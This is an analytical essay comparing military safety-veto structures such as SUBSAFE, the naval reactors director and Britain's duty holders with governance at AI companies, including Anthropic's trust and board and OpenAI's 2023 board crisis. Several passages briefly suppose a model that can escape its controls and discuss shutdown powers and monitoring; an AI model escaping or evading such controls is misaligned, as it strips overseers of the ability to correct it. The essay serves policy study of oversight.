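The drop in losses was almost certainly not just luck. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the 40 years before Sullivan's testimony, but it lost one. If losses happened at random at the earlier rate, the chance of so few would be well under one in 10,000.

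However, the old rate includes primitive submarines, two world wars and many kinds of accident that SUBSAFE was never meant to prevent. Leveson's list has only three losses between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE. Cochino sank in 1949 after battery explosions and a fire, and Stickleback sank in 1958 after a collision. The third, Thresher, is the only clear case of the kind of flooding that prompted the programme. One such loss in 18 years implies about 2.7 in the next 48, and the chance of none would be *e*^(−48/18), or about 7%. A rate based on a single accident is very uncertain, but the before-and-after comparison is clearly weaker than it looks.

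The dates also weaken the case for crediting the three separate offices with the safety record. The Navy made the safety and quality office an independent organisation within its directorate only in September 1985, so the first 22 years without losing a certified submarine came before the structure Sullivan described was in place. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency, and staff had begun to treat standards as goals. That is a good reason to think the independent office was useful, but no certified submarine had been lost before it was created, so the loss record can't show whether it prevented any losses.

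After Thresher, the Navy also limited how deep submarines could dive until it understood the accident, improved the system for emptying ballast tanks and added controls that let a crew close valves from a central position. Every year, staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Any of these changes could have saved a crew even if the programme manager had kept the final say. In 2005, USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port under its own power. This is evidence that the engineering worked, but weaker evidence about who should have authority over it.

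The structure could not stop a sufficiently senior commander from sending a submarine to sea without the required SUBSAFE inspections. In 1967, the head of the Navy allowed Scorpion a shorter overhaul and put off its inspections because Cold War demands made it hard to keep submarines in the yard. Scorpion sank the next year with 99 men aboard. Sullivan says the evidence points to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed, and Leveson considers an exploding torpedo most likely, so the deferral probably didn't cause the loss. The record of certified submarines excludes Scorpion because it had not had the inspections.

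### A director who is hard to remove

In the Navy, one director both runs the nuclear propulsion programme and is responsible for its safety. This seems to contradict the principle of separating safety authority from command, but the director has unusual protection from people who might want a reactor ready sooner.

President Reagan set out the arrangement in an executive order (Reagan Library, 1982). The director serves for eight years and holds two posts, one in the Navy and one in the Department of Energy. The Secretaries of the Navy and Energy appoint the director with the president's approval, and they can end the term early only if both agree. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. A naval officer who gets the job is nominated for the rank of admiral.

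In the Navy, the director reports to its highest officer and has direct access to the civilian secretary. In the Energy Department, the director reports through the head of the nuclear security agency but can go straight to the energy secretary, according to OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*. The director is responsible for reactors from research and design through to disposal, and has a say in choosing and training their operators. Somebody who must deal with a reactor for its whole life has less to gain from leaving a fault for the next person.

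The two secretaries may not be very independent of each other, because both serve the same president. If the president wanted the director gone, both might agree. The rule protects the director better against one impatient department than against the government as a whole.

A president also can't cancel the arrangement just by signing a new order, because Congress restated in December 2025 that the existing order remains in force until the law changes (Counsel Stack, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

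*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* credits the safety culture of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme with 55 years of success. Bowman was the programme's director at the time. The programme also had extensive technical control, selected its staff carefully and concentrated on one kind of machine, so its record isn't enough to tell how much the director's long term of office contributed.

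An AI company could give its head of safety a similar term, and require both the chief executive and a board committee to agree to a dismissal. Copying the other half of the arrangement, by making one executive responsible for both building and stopping models, would be riskier because, unlike the propulsion director, an AI executive with shares in the company might earn more by finishing before a competitor.

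### When greater risks go to higher ranks

Most American military equipment comes under a broader standard, MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It requires programmes to rate each hazard by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. Together, the two ratings give a risk level, and someone of the right rank must accept the risk before the military exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015), a presentation from Air Force headquarters, sets out who that is.

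The examples in the table come from the standard's own ratings.

| Risk level | Example | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A death that is likely to occur sometime in an item's life | The service's top acquisition official | Yes |
| Serious | A death that is unlikely but possible | An executive in charge of a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium | A death so unlikely that people can assume it won't happen | The programme manager | No |
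| Low | A minor injury that is unlikely but possible | The programme manager | No |

Unlike a veto, this standard only passes the decision to a more senior person, who can accept the risk however high it is. A programme manager can't quietly accept a serious danger alone, and a named official has to justify the decision later. But if that official wants the equipment as much as the manager does, the extra seniority may make no difference.

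The users' representative holds something close to a veto, because the official who accepts risks can't accept a High or Serious one without the representative's agreement. A command or agency fills this role, speaking for the people who will use the equipment or for those exposed during a test, through someone of the same rank as that official. Forbes explains that users need this power because they, not the officials who buy the equipment, will face the danger.

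That power shrinks once the equipment is in service. Read strictly, the rules would have required the Air Force to ground a whole fleet as soon as someone found a new High risk, until the right official accepted it. The Air Force changed its policy in September 2015. A programme manager now has 24 hours to report the risk, and the report starts a temporary acceptance, typically lasting several days, unless the acquisition official or the users' representative objects. Even if one of them objects, only the commanders who fly the aircraft can ground them, and each decides for their own part of the fleet.

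This made sense for the Air Force because grounding every aircraft could itself be dangerous. An AI company has less reason to do the same. If testers find that a model already in internal use can escape its controls, the company can usually switch it off for a few days and lose only some work. It could make a pause the default and require a senior manager to sign off before use resumes.

An AI company would also need to change the risk levels. The standard's worst category starts at one death or a loss of $10 million, so a single fatal accident gets the same severity rating as a disaster that kills millions. Suppose a company's staff estimate a one in two million chance that a model will help somebody kill ten million people. The expected toll is five deaths, but under the standard the chance would generally count as "improbable" and the risk as Medium, so the programme manager could accept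 it. The standard allows approved changes to its ratings, so the company could add a category for mass casualties and always send those risks to the board.

Whoever estimates the likelihood of an accident also influences who makes the decision. If a product team changes the rating of a possible fatal accident from "occasional" to "improbable", the decision moves from the top official to the team's own manager. Someone outside the team should therefore set the rating. For internal deployment, the company could also treat its security chief as the users' representative, because the model would have access to the systems the chief protects.

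The military still relies on the standard despite these drawbacks. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules dated 1 May, refers to the standard's risk levels.

### What Britain changed after the Nimrod crash

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot-air pipe, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

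The Nimrod had a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that OpenAI hopes to produce for its training runs. BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier, but it failed to identify the danger properly. In 2009, an independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but the project team accepted the work. QinetiQ, hired as an independent adviser, did too little to challenge it.

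Haddon-Cave blamed the ministry's organisation as well as individuals, ten of whom he named. Years of reorganisation had spread responsibility for airworthiness across many posts. Pressure to cut costs by 20% in five years had distracted the leaders in charge of equipment support from safety. The coroner, an outsider, had already said at the 2008 inquest that the fleet had never been airworthy and should stay on the ground until the ministry had fixed it. The government refused to ground the fleet, and the coroner had no power to force it to.

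Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 to write the safety rules for military flying, approve organisations and audit them. It later became part of a wider Defence Safety Authority. These regulators are separate from the commanders who fly the aircraft and the teams that buy them, but they remain inside the Ministry of Defence. This makes them more independent than a company's own safety department but less independent than a regulator outside the ministry.

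The ministry also named individual "duty holders" at three levels. The lowest is usually the commander of a base or a force of aircraft, the next is a more senior operational commander, and the highest is normally the head of the service. Each is personally responsible for the risk to life from flying under their command, and must keep it tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who can't do this must refer the risk upwards or stop the activity.

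The duty holder system ties risk acceptance to command more closely than MIL-STD-882E does. Risks still go to higher ranks, but the person who must accept them is the commander whose crews would die in an accident, and that commander can stop the flying. Personal responsibility gives duty holders a strong reason to ask awkward questions, but it may also make them too cautious or encourage them to collect signatures to protect themselves at an inquiry.

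It is hard to judge whether the reform has prevented accidents. The RAF retired this type of Nimrod in March 2010, just before the new authority started work, so the new rules were never applied to it. Fatal military crashes are also so rare that a few years without one prove little. Still, the RAF showed that it could stop an activity over missing evidence when it grounded its air cadet gliders in April 2014 because it couldn't be sure they were airworthy. Stopping cadets' flights is much easier than grounding aircraft that troops need in a war.

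An AI company could name a duty holder for every large training run and every model in use. The research director might be responsible for the training runs and the head of product for the models in use. This would fill a gap in OpenAI's governance framework, which doesn't specify who accepts the remaining risk. But a duty holder whose bonus depends on a launch would still have a conflict of interest, so the company would need a separate office to check the evidence.

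### Who approves autonomous weapons in the United States?

The military treats AI less strictly than submarines. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the defence department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

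Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military puts them into use. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both decisions. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Any one of them can block a weapon. AI companies would do well to copy the early review, because it comes before the developer has spent most of the money.

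The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including certain operator-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden mass attacks. The rule covers weapons, so a program that only recommends targets to an officer doesn't need the same approval, even though a bad recommendation could kill people. A company that applied its veto only to "autonomous" models could leave a similar gap.

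Testing has become weaker since then. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational tests of major weapons to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Congress had created the office in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to judge their own weapons. The office kept its legal duties but has fewer people to examine test plans and results, so it will have to accept more of the services' work without checking it. Hegseth said the change would remove duplication and save money, and a smaller office may well be faster.

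In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy to give the military the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, including obstacles to testing and certification. Hegseth argued in the strategy that moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't fully do what people intend. Someone who believes this will tend to see each safety review as a delay to remove.

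Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the department can change it much more easily than Congress can change the law protecting the nuclear propulsion programme. Congress has mainly asked for information. Its defence act of December 2025 requires the department to notify it of waivers under the directive. Lawmakers may object once notified, but the notification does not itself block a weapon.

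### How a customer can impose a veto

Private shipyards build the Navy's nuclear submarines, so SUBSAFE already applies to companies that need to make a profit. About 40,000 people work under the programme, and many of them are contractors. The Navy writes the requirements into its contracts for design, construction and repair. It decides which organisations may do the work, and assigns a government supervisor to check each contractor. The Navy won't certify a submarine without the required evidence, even if a shipyard manager thinks another inspection is a waste of money.

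SUBSAFE shows that a safety veto can survive in an organisation that has to make money. The customer holds the veto and pays for the extra work, and every shipyard that competes for the contract faces the same requirements. Leveson believes that most of SUBSAFE's important parts could work in private industry. She also notes that the main difference is in an organisation's basic goals, and that managers still need to support the rules when programmes fall behind.

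Contracts don't prevent people from falsifying evidence. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that supplied steel castings for Navy submarines falsified strength-test results from 1985 to 2017. The false results covered at least 240 batches, about half of the steel the foundry made for the Navy. She pleaded guilty in 2021. No submarine is known to have been lost because of the steel, but the weakness stayed hidden for three decades because the signed records that should have revealed it were false. An AI company that lets researchers record their own test results should have somebody else repeat a random sample of the tests.

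AI companies also lack a customer like the Navy. A shipyard can't sell a nuclear submarine elsewhere if the Navy rejects it, while a company with millions of users can do without a cautious one. No customer is present when a company trains a model or uses it internally. A government or a large cloud provider might have enough influence to make inspections a condition of a contract, but the contract would have to cover training and internal use to be much help.

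The Navy's contracts make submarines safer because the Navy wants them to be safe, even when that delays them. Other powerful customers may want less caution, as Microsoft reportedly did when it tested GPT-4 in India. In early 2026, the US defence department pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its models. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

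### How a company differs from a navy

The table compares the settings in ways that affect a veto.

| | Armed forces | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal command | Disobeying a lawful order can be a crime | Managers can dismiss staff, who can also resign |
| Career security | Ranks and pensions protect people, but superiors influence promotion | Many American employees can lose their jobs at short notice |
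| Profit and competition | No shareholders, but pressure from rival countries and budgets | Pressure from investors, customers and rival laboratories |
| Secrecy | Officials with clearance can inspect secret work | Outsiders usually need the company's permission or a legal right |
| Outside inspection | Legislatures, auditors and other parts of government | Evaluators under contract and some regulators |
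| Combat urgency | Delay can cost lives, so rules allow waivers | Delay usually costs money or position |
| Stability of the technology | A submarine takes about five years to build and serves for decades | A new model may replace the last one within months |

Command is less of an advantage than it seems, because military law backs an admiral who overrules a safety officer as much as it backs the officer's order to stop. Scorpion sailed without its inspections because the Navy's hierarchy worked as intended. Employees at an AI company are freer than service members to refuse an instruction they consider dangerous, or to resign and explain why, although most would risk their income and perhaps valuable shares.

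The difference in career security matters more. An officer who stops a submarine from sailing may miss a promotion, but normally keeps their rank and pension. A company's safety lead may lose their job, and their next employer may be a competitor with the same attitude to launches. Companies can reduce this difference with fixed terms of office and guaranteed severance pay.

Combat is the military's best reason for overriding a safety authority, and companies don't have a close equivalent. Some AI executives argue that slowing down an American company would let a hostile country take the lead. If that is true, delay could harm national security. But a company also gains commercially from being first, so its own executives are poor judges of whether the emergency is real. OpenAI's option to relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor resembles a wartime waiver, with OpenAI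 itself deciding whether there is an emergency.

Secrecy doesn't rule out inspection in the Navy or in AI companies. The Navy shows its submarine records to auditors from other facilities because they have clearance. AI companies have given evaluators access to unreleased models under confidentiality agreements. But the Navy's auditors belong to the organisation that set the requirements, while an AI company can decline to renew an evaluator's contract.

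The speed of AI development makes it difficult to copy SUBSAFE's detailed requirements, but it is a weaker objection to copying the structure. The Navy changed its own rules 37 times in 11 years, about once every three and a half months, before collecting them in a manual in 1974. The three offices would still work if the technical authority revised an AI company's tests that often, though the veto holders would have to accept that they would sometimes be applying outdated tests.

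### What a company could copy

A chief executive could introduce much of SUBSAFE by company rule. A launch could require agreement from the product manager, an office that sets the technical requirements and an office that checks the evidence. The company could refuse to count any test without a verifiable record, reopen approvals when somebody changes a model, and invite staff from other projects to audit the work. It could also name a duty holder for each model and refer decisions about greater risks to more senior people. None of this needs a new law, and most of it would be useful even if people in the company later disagreed about who should have the final say.

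Rules that are meant to bind a company's own leaders need outside support. A contract can protect a safety officer's pay and term, or let a major customer refuse a model that lacks safety evidence. Only a law can create an inspector whom the company can't dismiss, apply the same requirements to competitors, or make it an offence to falsify safety records. The nuclear propulsion director has this kind of legal protection, but the review of autonomous weapons mostly doesn't. This difference began to matter when the defence department's leaders wanted to move faster.

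Some of the Navy's advantages come from military service itself. The Navy can order every submarine to stay in shallow water the day after an accident, send the people who wrote the requirements to sea in the submarines they certify, and train staff throughout their careers on one type of vessel. Sullivan reports that many designers and senior managers join the sea trials. An AI executive can't share the danger from a model as directly, since much of it would affect strangers.

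A company can replace part of military discipline with technical controls. It could set its computers to block any large training run or model release until all three offices had entered their approval. An engineer under pressure from a manager could not then go ahead alone. But whoever administers those computers would need as much protection from the manager as the safety officer does.

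## What keeps a chief executive or a board from overriding the veto?

A chief executive who wants to launch a model over a safety officer's objection can usually avoid an open override by replacing the officer, changing the evidence or rewriting the rule. The launch then goes ahead with no override on record. A company that wants its veto to last has to protect it against these methods as well as open overrides.

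### Five ways to undo a veto

Suppose the head of safety at an AI company can block any model that succeeds at more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model succeeds at 24%, and the chief executive wants to release it next month.

The most direct way to override the veto is to replace the person who holds it. The chief executive could move the head of safety to another job and appoint someone who thinks 24% is close enough. Cutting the safety team's budget takes longer but attracts less attention. If the team shrinks from ten testers to four, it may not have time to run the hacking tasks, and then nobody will learn that the model scores 24%.

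The research department could also withhold information. It might give the testers an earlier version of the model that scored 17%, or describe the launch as a small update to a product they have already approved. The company could change the scoring so that a task counts only if the model succeeds three times in a row, which might bring the score down to 15%. Finally, it could rewrite the policy so that a score above 20% requires a discussion instead of a stop.

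Each of these changes can be innocent, since companies reorganise, budgets shrink and tests improve. A director who sees only one change can't tell whether somebody made it to get a model released. The timing is often better evidence. A threshold changed two weeks after a model has crossed it deserves more suspicion than one changed before anyone has tested the model.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

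From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

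Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told journalists that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pushed ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and those that paused could no longer do safety research on the newest models. It also said that model testing was still not precise enough to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold.

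Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, found the change understandable but worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

The new condition may rarely require Anthropic to stop. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that American developers are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If a lead of a few months does not count as significant, Anthropic would usually be free to continue.

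Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next training run that same month, which is some evidence that its leaders will accept delays for safety even when no rule requires it. But a safety officer who disagrees with those leaders now has to persuade them that stopping is a good idea, whereas under the old policy the officer could point to a commitment and say that the company had to stop.

The existing rules allowed this change. The previous version of the policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, which the board could approve after consulting the trust that elects some of the directors. Requiring board approval protects a veto from the chief executive only when the directors are willing to disagree with the chief executive and have enough power to win.

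### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors tried to use that power in 2023. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how the nonprofit's board voted on 17 November to remove Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and nobody disputed that they could dismiss him.

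Altman was back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Two of the directors who had dismissed Altman then resigned.

A later review found no product safety concern behind the dismissal, so it is a poor test of a safety veto and better evidence of what a board needs to win any fight with a chief executive. The directors had the legal power, but the staff could move to Microsoft and take much of OpenAI's value with them. The directors also gave the public only a brief, general reason, so employees who might have sided with them had little basis for doing so.

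Staff have less to accept when a board stops one model than when it dismisses a popular leader. The board could still face the same threat if the chief executive publicly opposed stopping the model and employees expected to lose money as a result.

### Who elects Anthropic's board?

In 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors that the turmoil at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its structure, was less certain. When TheWrap raised the possibility of a repeat for its article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, she answered, "Yes, I think we could."

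Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This protects directors who delay a profitable model from the complaint that they should have considered only profit. It does little for the public if directors balance those interests badly, because Delaware law generally lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how they did so.

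At Anthropic, an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep the directors committed to the public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes trustees with no financial stake in the company. They can generally elect and remove a majority of the board through a special "Class T" share.

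The word "generally" covers an important exception. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three of the board's seven directors by itself, and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

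Suppose the trust's three directors want to block a model's release and the three elected by shareholders want to allow it. The seventh director then has the deciding vote. If that director votes for release, the trust can't replace them unless the nominating committee agrees. The trust therefore controls three seats and shares the choice of the seventh director.

A vacancy on the board can matter as much as the rules that govern it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the user loops (2026) analysed the company's charter shortly before the prospectus appeared. The trust could then fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four had been vacant since May, so the trust had temporarily lost its majority. If the remaining six directors split evenly, the chief executive could break the tie. Management had not engineered this, because the trust itself was responsible for filling the vacancy.

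The founders control most other shareholder decisions through a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the vote. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, a company belonging to the seven founders holds the share, and any four of them can direct it. If they can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so if three remained, two of them could direct a majority of the votes.

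This arrangement was a late addition to the prospectus. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts and found no founder share in the first. The arrangement protects the company's safety decisions from public investors, who can't elect new directors to reverse an expensive delay. But it gives more power to the founders, who have a large financial interest of their own. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $26 billion at the price on 30 November. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $5 billion.

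The trust can't directly order a halt. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive either. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, and they would need a majority. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to remove them and might not be able to remove a majority.

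The board also has a two-member safety and risk committee. A board committee normally has whatever powers the full board gives it. Directors who wanted a strong veto could require this committee's approval before a dangerous training run or launch, but a later board majority could withdraw the requirement.

### Who can overrule the trust?

People who have studied Anthropic's documents disagree about whether anyone can override the trust. This is partly because they read different documents at different times, and for years Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement.

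The lawyers who designed the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act against its trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded from limited public information that, if stockholders could overrule, change or abolish the trust, Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked.

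In a later reading, loops found no clause in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. But loops assumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained some way to dissolve the trust, so the charter alone could not settle the question.

After the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Anthropic planned to give non-founder employees a "Class E" share that votes only on certain limited matters. On this reading, the founders can't overturn the trust's decision alone, but they need only their own staff's support. That is a weak safeguard if employees stand to make a lot of money from a vetoed model. OpenAI's staff backed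 Altman in 2023 while they were waiting to sell shares.

Mowshowitz had the newest and fullest document, so his reading is probably the best guide to the structure after the share sale, though it is still a commentator's interpretation of terms that no court has examined. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article from the week before the filing, said the trust could block important decisions, but on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Outsiders can't rely on such a power until they know what it covers and how others can cancel it.

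The trustees' expertise also matters. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security research institute, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. People with these backgrounds could recognise a chief executive who was misleading them, but they would need technical advisers to judge whether a model was about to escape its controls.

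### Protecting the people who say no

Directors and trustees depend on what they hear from inside the company. Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI's board relied on information from a Safety Advisory Group whose members the chief executive chose.

Caputo proposed borrowing protections from independent US agencies. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. The Fed also funds itself from interest on the securities it holds, so politicians can't punish it by cutting its budget. Under his plan, an AI company's board would have to ratify appointments to its safety teams, and the teams' members would be protected against removal. The teams would also have separate funding that didn't depend on the company's growth.

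These measures would block the first two of the five methods, replacement and budget cuts. They would help with the third, because safety staff could tell the board about missing information without risking their jobs. They would not stop the board itself from redefining a threshold or rewriting the policy.

Caputo accepts that the extra friction would slow decisions and that money spent on safety is not available for other useful work. He also notes that American courts have grown less willing to accept independent agencies, because such agencies limit the president's control of the executive branch. That constitutional objection doesn't apply to a private company, which can promise an officer a fixed term by contract. But if the company broke the contract by dismissing the officer, a court would usually award money and would seldom give them the job back. A company with enough to gain from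 a launch could therefore dismiss the officer and pay the damages.

A regulator can make the protection harder for a company to bypass. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, settled a privacy case against Facebook with a $5 billion penalty and a 20-year order. Facebook had to appoint compliance officers for its privacy programme, and only a committee of independent directors could approve or remove those officers, so Mark Zuckerberg and his managers could not dismiss them alone. Zuckerberg and the officers also had to certify regularly that the company was complying, and faced legal penalties for false statements. An outside assessor reviewed the programme every two years.

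The results are mixed at best. Two of the five commissioners had voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it left the company's incentives in place. In May 2023, the FTC alleged that Facebook had not fully complied. It cited the outside assessor, who had found gaps in the privacy programme large enough to pose substantial risks to the public. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, called the action a political stunt and pointed to the billions of dollars it had spent on privacy.

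The assessor's findings show that a company can have a protected officer and still have a weak programme. They don't show that the protection failed, since the programme might have been worse without it, and no similar company without such an order offers a clean comparison. NPR reported in 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews, and later that year the company cut jobs in the group that did them. Automation may have been sensible, but the case shows that protecting a few people's positions doesn't guarantee that they will have a team.

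Beyond protecting officers, the FTC proposed turning the outside assessor's report into a required sign-off. Meta could not have launched new or changed products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps.

### Vetoes that the law creates

Drug manufacturers already work under a sign-off of this kind. American rules require each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records and makes sure staff investigate errors. A batch shipped without this approval is legally "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with it, and selling it can be a crime.

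The law therefore creates the quality unit's veto as well as protecting it. Neither a factory manager nor the board can cancel it by memo. If the company's leaders override the unit, they break the law, and they can't argue afterwards that the policy was under revision.

The veto still depends on people using it. Inspectors from the FDA, which enforces these rules, regularly find that manufacturers have not written down or followed their quality units' procedures. The company hires and pays the unit's staff, so managers can pressure them. In the European Union, a named "qualified person" must certify each batch, which makes it harder to hide who approved it.

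An AI law could similarly require a safety unit to approve a training run or a release. But a quality unit compares thousands of batches with specifications that the manufacturer and the regulator settled before production, and if it rejects a batch, the company loses only that batch. An AI safety unit would make a few decisions a year, each worth far more, and would often have to argue about what the specification should be. Lawmakers could start with checkable requirements, such as working monitoring and a complete set of test results.

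Other proposals would give the veto to a government. In his November essay, Amodei called for rules "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. Such rules would cover the important decisions made before release. They would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, which would address the company's main reason for dropping its own pledge.

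A panel advising California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a narrower power the same month. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, state officials could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system if its developer refused to contain it. Developers of large systems would have to show in advance that they could shut them down, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

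A shutdown power is a veto over a system that is already running. It would have helped during an attack like the one on Hugging Face only if officials had learned of the attack in time, and even 48 hours would have been slow. The proposal also needs legislation. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law", and lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December.

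The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power applies to models on the European market, so it is much less useful against a model that a company only uses internally.

### Codes, accords and auditors

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring serious risks, and for checking that the whole process works. The people who monitor the risks must not also run research or product development. Signatories must give everyone who holds one of these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

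None of these people gets a veto. Signatories to the Code commit not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable, but they judge for themselves whether it is. The Code gives some protection to a veto that a company has already created, because a regulator could ask why the safety budget had halved or why the head of research had taken over the monitoring. The regulator would find it harder to prove that the reduced budget was inadequate.

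The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A board committee could learn through it that a chief executive had ignored a warning, but the accord by itself gives neither the committee nor the auditor a veto over a model. No court can enforce it, so a company that abandoned it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

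Illinois has made audits a legal requirement, which is harder for a company to drop than a promise made at the White House. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its published policy may discover an override that the company did not disclose. But audits usually come after the decision, so they may deter later overrides but usually can't stop the one they reveal.

Evaluators who work inside the company could learn of an objection much sooner, perhaps on the day somebody makes it, if they can read internal messages and watch the training run. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators and to give them "employee-like access". Mowshowitz says that bringing them in is the one part of Amodei's plan for a slower industry that Anthropic would carry out alone. Their presence makes it harder to withhold information, but it doesn't protect the objector, and they can't stop the run without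 a further agreement or law.

Evaluators also have reasons to be tactful. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they can keep working with them. The Californian panel suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. If the state assigned them, a company could not respond to a critical report by choosing a more agreeable auditor the next year. This would protect evaluators much as Caputo's plan protects the safety team.

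Whistleblower protection covers cases that the evaluators miss. The panel would extend California's existing rules to contractors and former employees. A head of safety who is dismissed after objecting could then speak to the authorities with legal protection. The model may already be in use by then, so whistleblowing too mainly reveals an override after it has happened, though a chief executive who expects to be reported may hesitate to dismiss anyone.

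### What if the veto holder is wrong?

If nobody can override a veto, its holder has the final say and may use it badly. A safety officer might block a model because of a faulty test, because a rival team built it, or to win a larger budget. A government might block a company's model because the company had criticised it. Stronger protection against dismissal also keeps a bad holder in the post for longer.

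One answer is to let the veto holder delay a release for a fixed period rather than block it permanently. Suppose a reviewer objects to ten models over several years, six of them safe and four unsafe. A final veto stops all ten. With a 14-day hold, the chief executive studies each objection, agrees to stop three of the unsafe models, and releases the other seven after the delay. Compared with a final veto, the company gains six useful models but also releases an unsafe one.

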